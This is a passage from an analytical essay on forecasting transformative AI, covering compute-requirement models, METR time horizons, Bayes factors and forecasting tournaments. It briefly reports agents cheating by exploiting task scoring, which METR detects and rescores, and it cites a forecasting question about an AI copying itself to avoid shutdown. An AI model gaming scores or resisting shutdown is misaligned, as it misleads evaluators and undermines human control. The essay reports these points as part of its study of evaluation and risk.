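Only the fifth and sixth reasons are observations of what models could do, and she ranked both well below the change of bar. Her factor of three is therefore a poor estimate of k in the table above. Most of it came from thinking harder about the problem and correcting inputs, which a forecaster could have done in 2020.

Cotra also listed evidence for later dates, which she considered weaker overall. Companies had commercialised language models less vigorously than she expected. Asked what she had hoped to see, she mentioned personal assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and coding assistants that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did at the time. Coding agents have since become a large business, so a forecaster repeating her update today would have to drop that reason or count commercialisation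 as evidence for earlier dates.

Given the bar she set in 2022, progress on AI research itself is also the most relevant kind of partial success. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated a 1.9x speed-up (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) by comparing growth in the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up and attributed most of it to AI. Employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the strongest internal model, which shows that self-reports are a poor measure of the speed of research as a whole.

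thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her 2022 bar was higher because it required AI to speed up progress "manyfold". Outsiders also can't easily check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

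### METR's time horizons

The longest-running measure of partial success is METR's series of time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to predict the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person.

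| Model | Release or evaluation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first two figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). The horizon doubled at least eight times in the three years from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, or about once every four and a half months.

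This trend gives a rough estimate of the requirement. If the horizon doubles every four months and effective compute grows 15x a year, each doubling takes about 0.4 OOM. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or about 2.7 OOM. If the horizon doubled only every seven months, as METR originally estimated, the same increase would take 4.8 OOM. A year-long horizon therefore falls inside the 3-OOM window at the faster rate but outside it at the slower one. The starting point could also change this result, because Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the cut assumes.

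AI Futures Project similarly used METR's time horizon measurements in its original model to set the effective compute required for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

But the series has several problems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the reading for Mythos Preview is best treated as a lower bound. Agents also sometimes cheat by exploiting a task's scoring instead of doing the task. METR checks for this automatically and manually, and human reviewers rescore the runs they judge to be cheating, so a model's horizon depends partly on their decisions. METR described its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

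Equal proportional increases in time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this range, where difficulty barely changes, so the later rise from 1 hour to 16 is better evidence that models are getting closer to TAI.

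The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

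METR's latest measurements go beyond tasks that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where a task needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

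### From 20% of tasks to all of them

To infer the compute requirement from partial success, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much more compute full success takes. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, calls this the effective FLOP gap. He defines it as the effective compute needed for AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks, divided by the effective compute needed for AI that could readily do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 10,000, or 4 orders of magnitude. His median requirement for all the tasks was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, so the 20% level would take 1e32 FLOP.

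Davidson gave arguments for a smaller gap as well as a larger one. Chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if people had bred them for it, and human brains have only about three times as many synapses. Tripling a model's size takes about ten times the training compute, so the gap could be as small as 1 OOM. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, which extrapolates to about 60 points for a threefold difference. It's also hard to automate 20% of a job whose tasks depend on one another, so AI that can readily do 20% of the work may already be close to doing all of it.

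Those arguments treat intelligence as a single scale, but Davidson argues for a large gap because AI has strong advantages at particular tasks. It can memorise huge amounts of text, it never gets tired, and it learns best where data is plentiful and answers are easy to check. Machines already do perhaps 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, most of it in farming, using methods that are far from able to do the rest. Even among language benchmarks, he expected scaled-up models to solve some with about 4 OOM less compute than others, and tasks across the economy vary more than benchmarks do.

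Existing models may already be at the 20% level, since Claude Fable 5.2's results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that it could do between 15% and 41% of remote work. Estimates based on revenue are far lower. Davidson equated $3 trillion a year of economic impact with about 6% of cognitive tasks, and on that scale OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $135 billion would correspond to about 0.3%. Revenue understates what models could do, but it would have to do so by a factor of about 50 to be consistent with even the 15% figure, which is a lot.

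If we assume, for illustration, that models reached 20% at the cut of 1.2e29 FLOP, Davidson's gap would put the requirement at about 1.2e33 FLOP, almost 3 OOM below his median. The table applies this calculation to the example prior, assuming that the gap's logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 OOM, an invented figure.

| Median gap from 20% to all tasks | Within 3 OOM of the cut | Above 1e35 FLOP | Median (FLOP) |
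|---|---|---|---|
| No information (truncation only) | 42% | 23% | 4e32 |
| 100x | 67% | 2% | 2e31 |
| 1,000x | 52% | 4% | 1e32 |
| 10,000x (Davidson) | 36% | 10% | 5e32 |

All three gaps move probability away from requirements above 1e35, but they differ in how much of it goes to the nearest requirements. With a gap of 100x, the result is close to the factor of three in the first table. With Davidson's gap, the next 3 OOM get less probability than they do under truncation, because a model that can do 20% of tasks still needs about 4 OOM more. Most of the probability ends up between 1e32 and 1e35.

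So a forecaster can treat partial success as strong evidence against very high compute requirements without concluding that TAI is close. If models are still well short of 20%, as the revenue figures suggest, the estimates in every row of the table should also move further out.

### What would justify a factor of three

The factor requires a gap of around 100x, which the Remote Labor Index gives some support for. The best score on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. If effective compute grew 15x a year over that period and the pass rate follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of compute, raising the pass rate from 20% to 95% takes about 40x more effective compute (1.6 OOM).

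This calculation attributes gains to compute even though they came partly from larger budgets and from making agents check their own work. It also covers only the self-contained projects in the index, and the work the index leaves out may need the most compute.

The factor would deserve more confidence if models improved about as fast on hard-to-check work as on coding. A 40x gap on one kind of task would be compatible with a 10,000x gap across the economy if the checkable tasks approached 100% while the remaining tasks barely improved.

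### The case that the requirement is still far away

Much of the recent improvement probably came from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which may end soon. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that reinforcement learning has grown about tenfold a year since 2024, and predicts that this growth will slow once it takes up a sizeable share of training compute. In one of the post's scenarios, time horizons are again doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. Gains from longer answers are also limited, because users pay for the compute for each answer.

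Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of posts on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that each further step in performance takes a multiple of the previous compute, and that developers could increase reinforcement learning so quickly only because they started from so little. If he is right, developers would take longer to cross each OOM, which would delay TAI even if the requirement stays the same. The time-horizon trend would also be a worse guide to the requirement, because it would reflect a burst of gains that took little compute and won't repeat.

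In the discussion of her 2022 update, Cotra said she expected the chance of TAI in a given year to be unusually high during the spending boom and to fall afterwards, since companies cannot keep multiplying their budgets indefinitely. Probability placed on nearby compute requirements therefore affects a forecast more than probability placed on distant ones, because developers can reach the nearby requirements before spending growth slows.

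Reinforcement learning also favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, as do most benchmarks. Models could therefore become excellent at a growing list of checkable tasks while the compute needed for other tasks remained far above current levels. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful fits this view.

Reliability also matters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, has objected to METR's use of a 50% success rate, which no employer would accept from a worker. Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of going wrong per unit of task length. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at 16-hour tasks 50% of the time would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 5 hours, and 99% of the time at tasks of 14 minutes.

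METR's data only partly fit Ord's model. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and always failed about a third, with mixed results on the rest. This pattern looks more like missing skills than random slips. If a company could tell which tasks an AI system always completes, it could safely hand those over, but the tasks the system always fails are a bigger problem than Ord's model implies.

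AI models seem to do worse on real work inside AI companies than on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He argues that the gap is widening, because the length of task that models complete at 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

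Naam's case is strong on the level of performance and weaker on its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for longer tasks:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than March's agents did on tasks half as long. If success keeps falling by about 11 points each time the task length doubles, the length at which agents succeed 23% of the time quadrupled in seven months, or doubled every three and a half months. That is at least as fast as METR's trend. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and they vary by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

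Both sets of results can be true if agents are quickly getting better at hard tasks while still making mistakes on easy ones. Progress on hard tasks matters more for Cotra's research-based bar, because a researcher can discard failed attempts. If the bar is automating most cognitive work, mistakes on easy tasks matter at least as much, because somebody has to check everything the agent does.

A forecaster can treat these weaknesses as evidence too. Suppose that a requirement within 3 OOM of the cut makes the partial successes three times as likely and the failures at judgement and reliability half as likely. The combined factor is 1.5, which puts 53% of the example prior within 3 OOM of the cut and the median at 9e31 FLOP. A gap of 1,000x, between the 40x from the Remote Labor Index and Davidson's 10,000x, gives almost the same answer. A factor of 1.5 seems a better default than a factor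 of three, which assumes the checkable tasks are typical of the rest.

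## Why can so little of a forecast be falsified before its target date?

The updates so far have all been to one forecaster's distribution. If two forecasters disagree about when TAI will arrive, several years without it give an observer little evidence about which of them to trust, because both probably expected it not to arrive in those years.

### The survival ratio

A forecaster's survival probability, S(t), is the probability they gave to there being no TAI by date t. Someone who gave a 10% chance of TAI by today has a survival probability of 0.90. If TAI has not arrived, S(t) is also the likelihood of what the observer has seen, so the Bayes factor between forecasters A and B is

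Bayes factor = S_A(t) ÷ S_B(t)

Checking more often does not produce more evidence. An observer who updates every year multiplies S(1) by S(2) ÷ S(1), then by S(3) ÷ S(2), and so on. After n years the product is S(n), the same as for an observer who checks only once, in year n.

The table compares several forecasters with a rival who gave only a 1% chance of TAI by now.

| Chance given to TAI by now | Survival probability | Bayes factor in the rival's favour |
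|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9.9 |

If one forecaster had given transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by now and another had given it 1%, an observer who initially trusted them equally would now favor the second by 52% to 48%. Even if the first forecaster had given it a 50% chance, the observer's trust in that forecaster would have fallen only from 50% to 34%.

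The absence of TAI by a given date can also count only so much against a forecast. If a forecaster gave probability p to TAI arriving by then, its absence favors a rival forecast by a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ (1 − p), because no rival can have given its absence a probability above 1. Cotra's 2020 model gave about 8% by 2030. If 2030 passes without TAI, the ratio against that forecast will be less than 1.1 to 1, even compared with a rival who was certain TAI would not arrive by then. For the ratio to reach 10 to 1, a forecaster must have given at least 90%.

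The same limit applies to compute requirements. With a hard cut, the survival probability is the share of the distribution above the cut. Assuming algorithmic progress of 3x a year, the largest runs of 2025 leave 68% of the example prior and 93% of the Direct Approach distribution above the cut, so the Bayes factor is only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the Direct Approach distribution. The absence of transformative AI so far raises the example prior's median by 1.6 OOM but barely helps an observer choose between the two distributions.

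### Medians of 2 and 24 years

Suppose that in 2026 one forecaster has a median of 2028 and another has a median of 2050. Each thinks the yearly chance of TAI is constant for as long as it has not arrived. The yearly rates are ln 2 ÷ 2, or 0.347, and ln 2 ÷ 24, or 0.029. After t years of silence the Bayes factor against the first forecaster is

exp((0.347 − 0.029) × t)

This reaches 1.9 after two years, at the first forecaster's median date, and takes a little over seven years to reach 10. By then the first forecaster's median date is more than five years past, and they had given only an 8% chance to a wait this long.

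If TAI arrives, the observer compares the probability that each forecaster gave to its arrival at that moment. For an arrival at the end of year 2, the ratio is 12 (the ratio of the two rates) times 0.53 (the ratio of the survival probabilities), or about 6 to 1 in favour of the first forecaster. Because the rates differ so much, even an arrival after seven years would slightly favour the first forecaster, although TAI's absence up to the day before would have favoured the second by 9 to 1.

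A year without transformative AI is weak evidence because both forecasters thought it likely. For the first year, the forecaster with the short median gave this outcome a 71% chance and the other gave it 97%. An observer who trusted them equally would give it 84%, and seeing it happen would lower their trust in the first forecaster from 50% to 42%. If transformative AI arrived that year instead, that trust would rise to 91%. So the observer should expect a run of small moves toward the later date and perhaps one large move back. Someone who looks only at the years without transformative AI could easily conclude that people with short timelines keep being wrong, even though those people also expected most of those years to pass without it.

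A forecast can be tested much better if it concentrates probability in a few years. A third forecaster, for example, might give 30% to each of the third, fourth and fifth years from now and 10% to everything later. The table shows how the continued absence of transformative AI would affect the two forecasters with early dates, each compared with the one whose median is 24 years away.

| Years without TAI | Constant rate, median 2 years | 90% in years 3 to 5 |
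|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 against | 1.03 to 1 in favour |
| 2 | 1.9 to 1 against | 1.06 to 1 in favour |
| 3 | 2.6 to 1 against | 1.3 to 1 against |
| 4 | 3.6 to 1 against | 2.2 to 1 against |
| 5 | 4.9 to 1 against | 8.7 to 1 against |

The third forecaster gets no evidence for two years, and then nearly all of it in the next three. Few people publish forecasts like this about TAI. One exception is MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who as a teenager in 1999 named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could improve itself into something far beyond humans. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) gives his younger self some credit for being plainly wrong in a way he could notice. He could have avoided that by giving a very wide distribution.

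### Four more ways to escape a test

Even a forecaster with a narrow date would be hard to test if nobody could agree on what counts as a miss.

Developers cannot observe the compute requirement until they meet it. A failed run sets a lower limit on it but does not show whether the next order of magnitude will be enough. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date without knowing today's minimum. He thinks compute forecasts have the same problem. They extrapolate the hardware trend, which is easy to graph, but predicting a date also depends on knowing how fast knowledge of AI will grow and how much compute a given level of knowledge requires.

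Definitions of TAI can also change. The best evidence of how much the definition matters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting, and 89 experts on existential risks. In a survey at the end, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or a comparably profound transformation. The median expert gave 16% for TAI and 25% for AGI.

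In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports that superforecasters' answers varied with the wording of the question even when the definition stayed the same. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072. They also gave a 3% chance of growth above 15% in any year by 2100, but a 3.75% chance of the same event by 2070. If a forecaster's probability changes this much with the wording, it may be hard to tell afterwards which forecast failed.

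Forecasters can also refit a model after its date starts to look wrong. Yudkowsky cites a rule attributed to Charles Platt that people always predict strong AI is about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050, thirty years later, and Yudkowsky suspected that adjustable inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress had made that result possible.

But a rolling thirty-year forecast isn't necessarily a mistake, because anyone who is sure that the yearly chance of transformative AI is constant will always put the median the same distance ahead. If someone had held this view since 1988 with a thirty-year median, 38 years without transformative AI would have lowered the odds on it by a factor of at most 2.4. The pattern does show that these forecasts are very hard to falsify, since a person who repeats "thirty years" out of habit would produce exactly the same numbers.

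Finally, most forecasts assume that nothing will stop developers from training larger models. Cotra's model estimated when compute would become affordable if spending, prices and algorithms followed business-as-usual trends. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported that it had paused training of its latest models. With effective compute growing 15x a year, a two-week pause forgoes only about 0.05 OOM of growth. A one-year pause would forgo 1.2 OOM, and the absence of transformative AI during that year would be very weak evidence against a forecast that assumed no pause.

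This exception is easy to abuse if the forecaster decides afterwards which slowdowns were large enough to matter. Forecasters can't ignore it, though, because developers are more likely to pause when their models alarm them. TAI's absence may therefore be least informative in the years when TAI is closest.

### The date and inputs of Cotra's report

Within five years of Cotra's report, researchers could test its assumptions about spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress against real data, but they still can't test its date. Her figure for algorithmic progress was badly wrong, and effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x she and Davidson expected. The median date of about 2050 is still 24 years away, and nothing that has happened contradicts it.

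In a 2026 retrospective published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander nonetheless says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", while acknowledging that AGI has not arrived. He bases this judgement on the corrected inputs and on the views of other forecasters, who now mostly expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

This is a reasonable way to reject a forecast, but it only refutes the combination of a compute requirement and a growth rate. If Cotra's requirement distribution is right and effective compute keeps growing at the measured rate, then 2050 is much too late. A forecaster who wants to keep 2050 can give up either assumption. For example, the faster growth could last from 2020 to 2030 and then fall back to the rate Cotra and Davidson expected. Developers would then have nearly 5 OOM more effective compute in 2050 than they expected, and raising the median requirement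 by 5 OOM would restore the old date. That looks like special pleading, but no measurement available in 2026 could rule it out.

The model's uncertainty range was too narrow at the early end. Alexander notes that it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies risks from AI, as saying that the model used single values for the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline when it should have used distributions. Allowing for algorithms to improve by anywhere from 1.3x to 3x a year would have given more probability to the 2030s and made it clearer that the result depended on this rate.

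### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky made his objection in 2021 as a long imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters and then with Open Philanthropy. He argued that the first AGI would use computation very differently from a brain, just as it would use electricity differently. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought an estimate based on the brain's operations deserved no more weight than that inference, no matter how many anchors Cotra averaged or how wide she made the resulting range of estimates.

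Yudkowsky argued that a model that could really calculate the date of AGI should also make bold predictions about the next few years. He predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away, and that it would be "exactly as informative" as Cotra's. The Open Philanthropy he imagines replies that it published a wide distribution, so it isn't claiming to predict the date precisely. It also says that Yudkowsky must have a median too, at least implicitly, and should have to meet the same standard.

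The survival ratio supports both sides of this exchange. A wide distribution implies little about the near future, so a forecaster who holds one can't be blamed for making no bold predictions. But that forecaster also gets little credit for being right. If TAI arrives in 2050, someone who spread the probability evenly over a century will have given that year 1%, and so will anyone who spread it the same way for reasons unrelated to brains, so the arrival wouldn't favor one's reasoning over the other's.

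Yudkowsky's demand was fair, and he partly showed how to meet it. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a fixed task halves only every two to three years. If so, the methods of early 2017 should have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice its compute, and the methods of 2006 should have been able to play professional Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Yudkowsky found both implications absurd. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues later supported him on the first, since the older LSTM networks needed many times the Transformer's compute to perform as well. In 2020, Cotra could therefore have tested this assumption, the one input that turned out to be badly wrong, against past progress.

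His own checkable remarks have a mixed record. He doubted that mixture-of-experts models would go anywhere, though he added that he would not have drawn attention to them if he had thought they were promising. Many of the largest models now use a mixture of experts. He also suspected that scaling up the existing GPT design would stall at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That claim is harder to judge, because models have gone well past GPT-4 with the help of reinforcement learning and longer answers, which were not part of the design he had in mind.

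### Who won the argument?

Alexander judges that Cotra was mostly right about method. Yudkowsky expected a paradigm change that no smooth measure of algorithmic progress could capture. As of 2026, Alexander saw only one kink in the trends since Cotra's report, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and he thinks it was too small to count. But he finds Yudkowsky's argument for earlier dates sound. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would come early either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers facing a long wait would find something better.

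A published reply to the retrospective disputes this. It argues that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they altered the relationship between compute and performance that Cotra's model relied on. Successive GPT models had each used about two orders of magnitude more training compute than the one before, but GPT-5 used less than about one order of magnitude more than GPT-4. The reply also objects to averaging the anchors. Errors cancel when each estimate is off by a factor of two or so, but most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms. The reply argues that a process that produces such an estimate gives no reason to trust its other estimates, even if the extremes happen to cancel.

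A commenter on the reply argues that giving models more compute per question soon costs more than hiring people, so the change matters much less than the many orders of magnitude gained from training. The dispute is about how much a one-off gain can change the trend, which has to be judged from the next few years of data.

It is too early to score the two forecasts on accuracy, as the reply does when it calls Cotra's bad and Yudkowsky's much better, because neither predicted event has happened. Yudkowsky declined to give a median, but he once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. If we treat that as a 50% chance by 2030, against Cotra's 8%, arrival by then would favour Yudkowsky by about 6 to 1, and non-arrival would favour Cotra by about 1.8 to 1. Data has already shown that Cotra's algorithmic input was wrong and that Yudkowsky was right to distrust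 it.

### What the tournament could check early

The XPT asked about several inputs to Cotra's model, so we can separate the disagreements that are resolved quickly from those that aren't. Hadshar compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's 2022 values.

| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
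| Doubling time of that cost afterwards | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 (2025) | 7e17 (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, from better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Putting the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model moves its median date for TAI from 2050 to about 2090. The original model gives an 8% probability of TAI by 2030 and the modified version gives 3%, so eight years without TAI would favor the modified version by a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 to 1.

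The forecasts could be told apart much sooner by their inputs. Hadshar made the same comparison for the Direct Approach and noted that GPT-4 had probably cost about $50 million to train by August 2022. The superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was therefore probably already too low when they gave it. Cotra's figure of $1 billion was still far above the cost of any known training run in 2023.

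The disagreement about growth in spending was even larger. Epoch AI's 80% interval for yearly growth was 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters' 90% interval was 6% to 11%. Grok 4, roughly three years after GPT-4, used about 25 times as much compute. If spending had grown by 11% a year, it would have risen 1.4x in that time, and compute would have had to become 18 times cheaper to make up the difference. At Cotra's rate of price decline, it would have become only 2.3 times cheaper. Three years of data were enough to show that the superforecasters' range was much too low, although the median dates that Hadshar got from the two sets of inputs, 2036 and 2065, are still years away.

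Other inputs are harder to check than they seem. Hadshar judged in 2023 that Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar would prove more accurate than the superforecasters'. But GPT-4's estimated 2e25 FLOP for about $50 million works out to 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which is close to the XPT figure and nearly ten times lower than Cotra's. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the XPT asked for a chip's retail price at launch, Cotra allowed for the discounts large buyers get, and the cost of a training run also includes idle time and other equipment. For algorithms, the XPT asked only about image recognition up to 2030. The forecasts of long-run halving times won't resolve until 2050 or 2100.

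The XPT had no question about the compute requirement. With the superforecasters' own inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070 and the Direct Approach gives 53%, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. The odds implied by 35% are 14 times those implied by 3.75%, and none of the input questions could close that gap, because most of the superforecasters' doubt was about the models' assumptions. If 2070 passes without TAI, that will favour their 3.75% over the 35% by only 1.5 to 1.

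### Did accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

If the people who did best on near-term questions also tended to agree about the distant future, an observer could rely on their judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looked for this pattern using the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, which covered AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons.

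Superforecasters and domain experts in the tournament had almost equal overall accuracy, and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

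The AI questions alone look different. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
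| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster AI progress raises all of them, so together they may not favour the domain experts by much more than the factor of 2 to 4 that each gives alone. Multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would give about 65 to 1. Even so, a single benchmark question distinguished the two groups better than another eight years without transformative AI would distinguish Cotra's model from its XPT version.

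The experts' better results on AI may reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field rather than insight into AI. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in AI.

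*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin and were still doing so in the second year, by which time machine-learning researchers had improved. The review recommends tracking forecasters on milestones 6 to 24 months away and using the results to decide how much weight to give their longer forecasts. That seems sensible for benchmarks, but the XPT has produced no evidence yet that accuracy carries over to questions decades away.

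The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1.

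## Which observations before the target date would carry real weight?

Years without TAI are only weak evidence about a forecast, so forecasters need other evidence in the meantime. To be useful, an interim observation must be one to which people who disagree about the compute requirement assign clearly different probabilities, and its outcome must be known within a year or two. It must also be something developers can't produce just by aiming at it, because a result they can achieve with enough effort is likely whatever the requirement is.

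To compare candidate observations, suppose there are two views. The low view is that TAI needs at most 3 OOM more effective compute than the largest runs use today, and the high view is that it needs more. With effective compute growing 15x a year, developers would cover 3 OOM by about the middle of 2029. Even odds are a reasonable place to start, because the factor of 1.5 for partial success left 53% of the example prior within 3 OOM of the 2025 cut.

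### Scoring a question before anyone knows the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a measure of how informative a question is. A forecaster gives the probability of some important distant event U, the probability of a nearer event C, and the probability of U if C happens. The value of information is the average size of the forecaster's update, counting both answers:

value of information = P(C) × D(C) + P(not C) × D(not C)

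Here D measures how far the forecaster's belief about U moves. If the probability of U goes from p to q, then

D = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

An observation's value can be expressed as a percentage of the maximum by dividing it by the value of learning U for certain, which is −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

The institute's example is a forecaster called Alice, who gives an existential catastrophe from AI a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. D, which measures how far her estimate moves, is 0.018 in the first case and 0.006 in the second, or about 0.010 on average when weighted by the chance of each. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.50, so the 2030 question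 is worth about 2% as much.

By the same measure, waiting is likely to reveal little unless TAI arrives. Suppose an observer equally trusts the two forecasters with constant yearly chances and medians of 2 and 24 years. Waiting a year to see whether TAI arrives would, on average, resolve about 11% of the observer's uncertainty about which forecaster is right. But 9 of those 11 percentage points come from the chance that TAI does arrive, and only 1.5 come from the far likelier outcome that it doesn't.

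Suppose instead that a question resolves within the year, the first forecaster gives a 60% chance of a yes, and the second gives 20%. The answer would remove about 12% of the uncertainty about which forecaster is right, with 7.5 percentage points coming from a possible yes and 5 from a possible no.

### What makes a question informative?

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would change people's estimates of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events these would be, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each question, and the researchers kept 13 for a survey with about 20 minutes per question.

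The same forecasters also rated 10 AI questions with the most users on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and drawing an ineffective response, scored 6.3% of the maximum, while the best platform question scored 0.28%.

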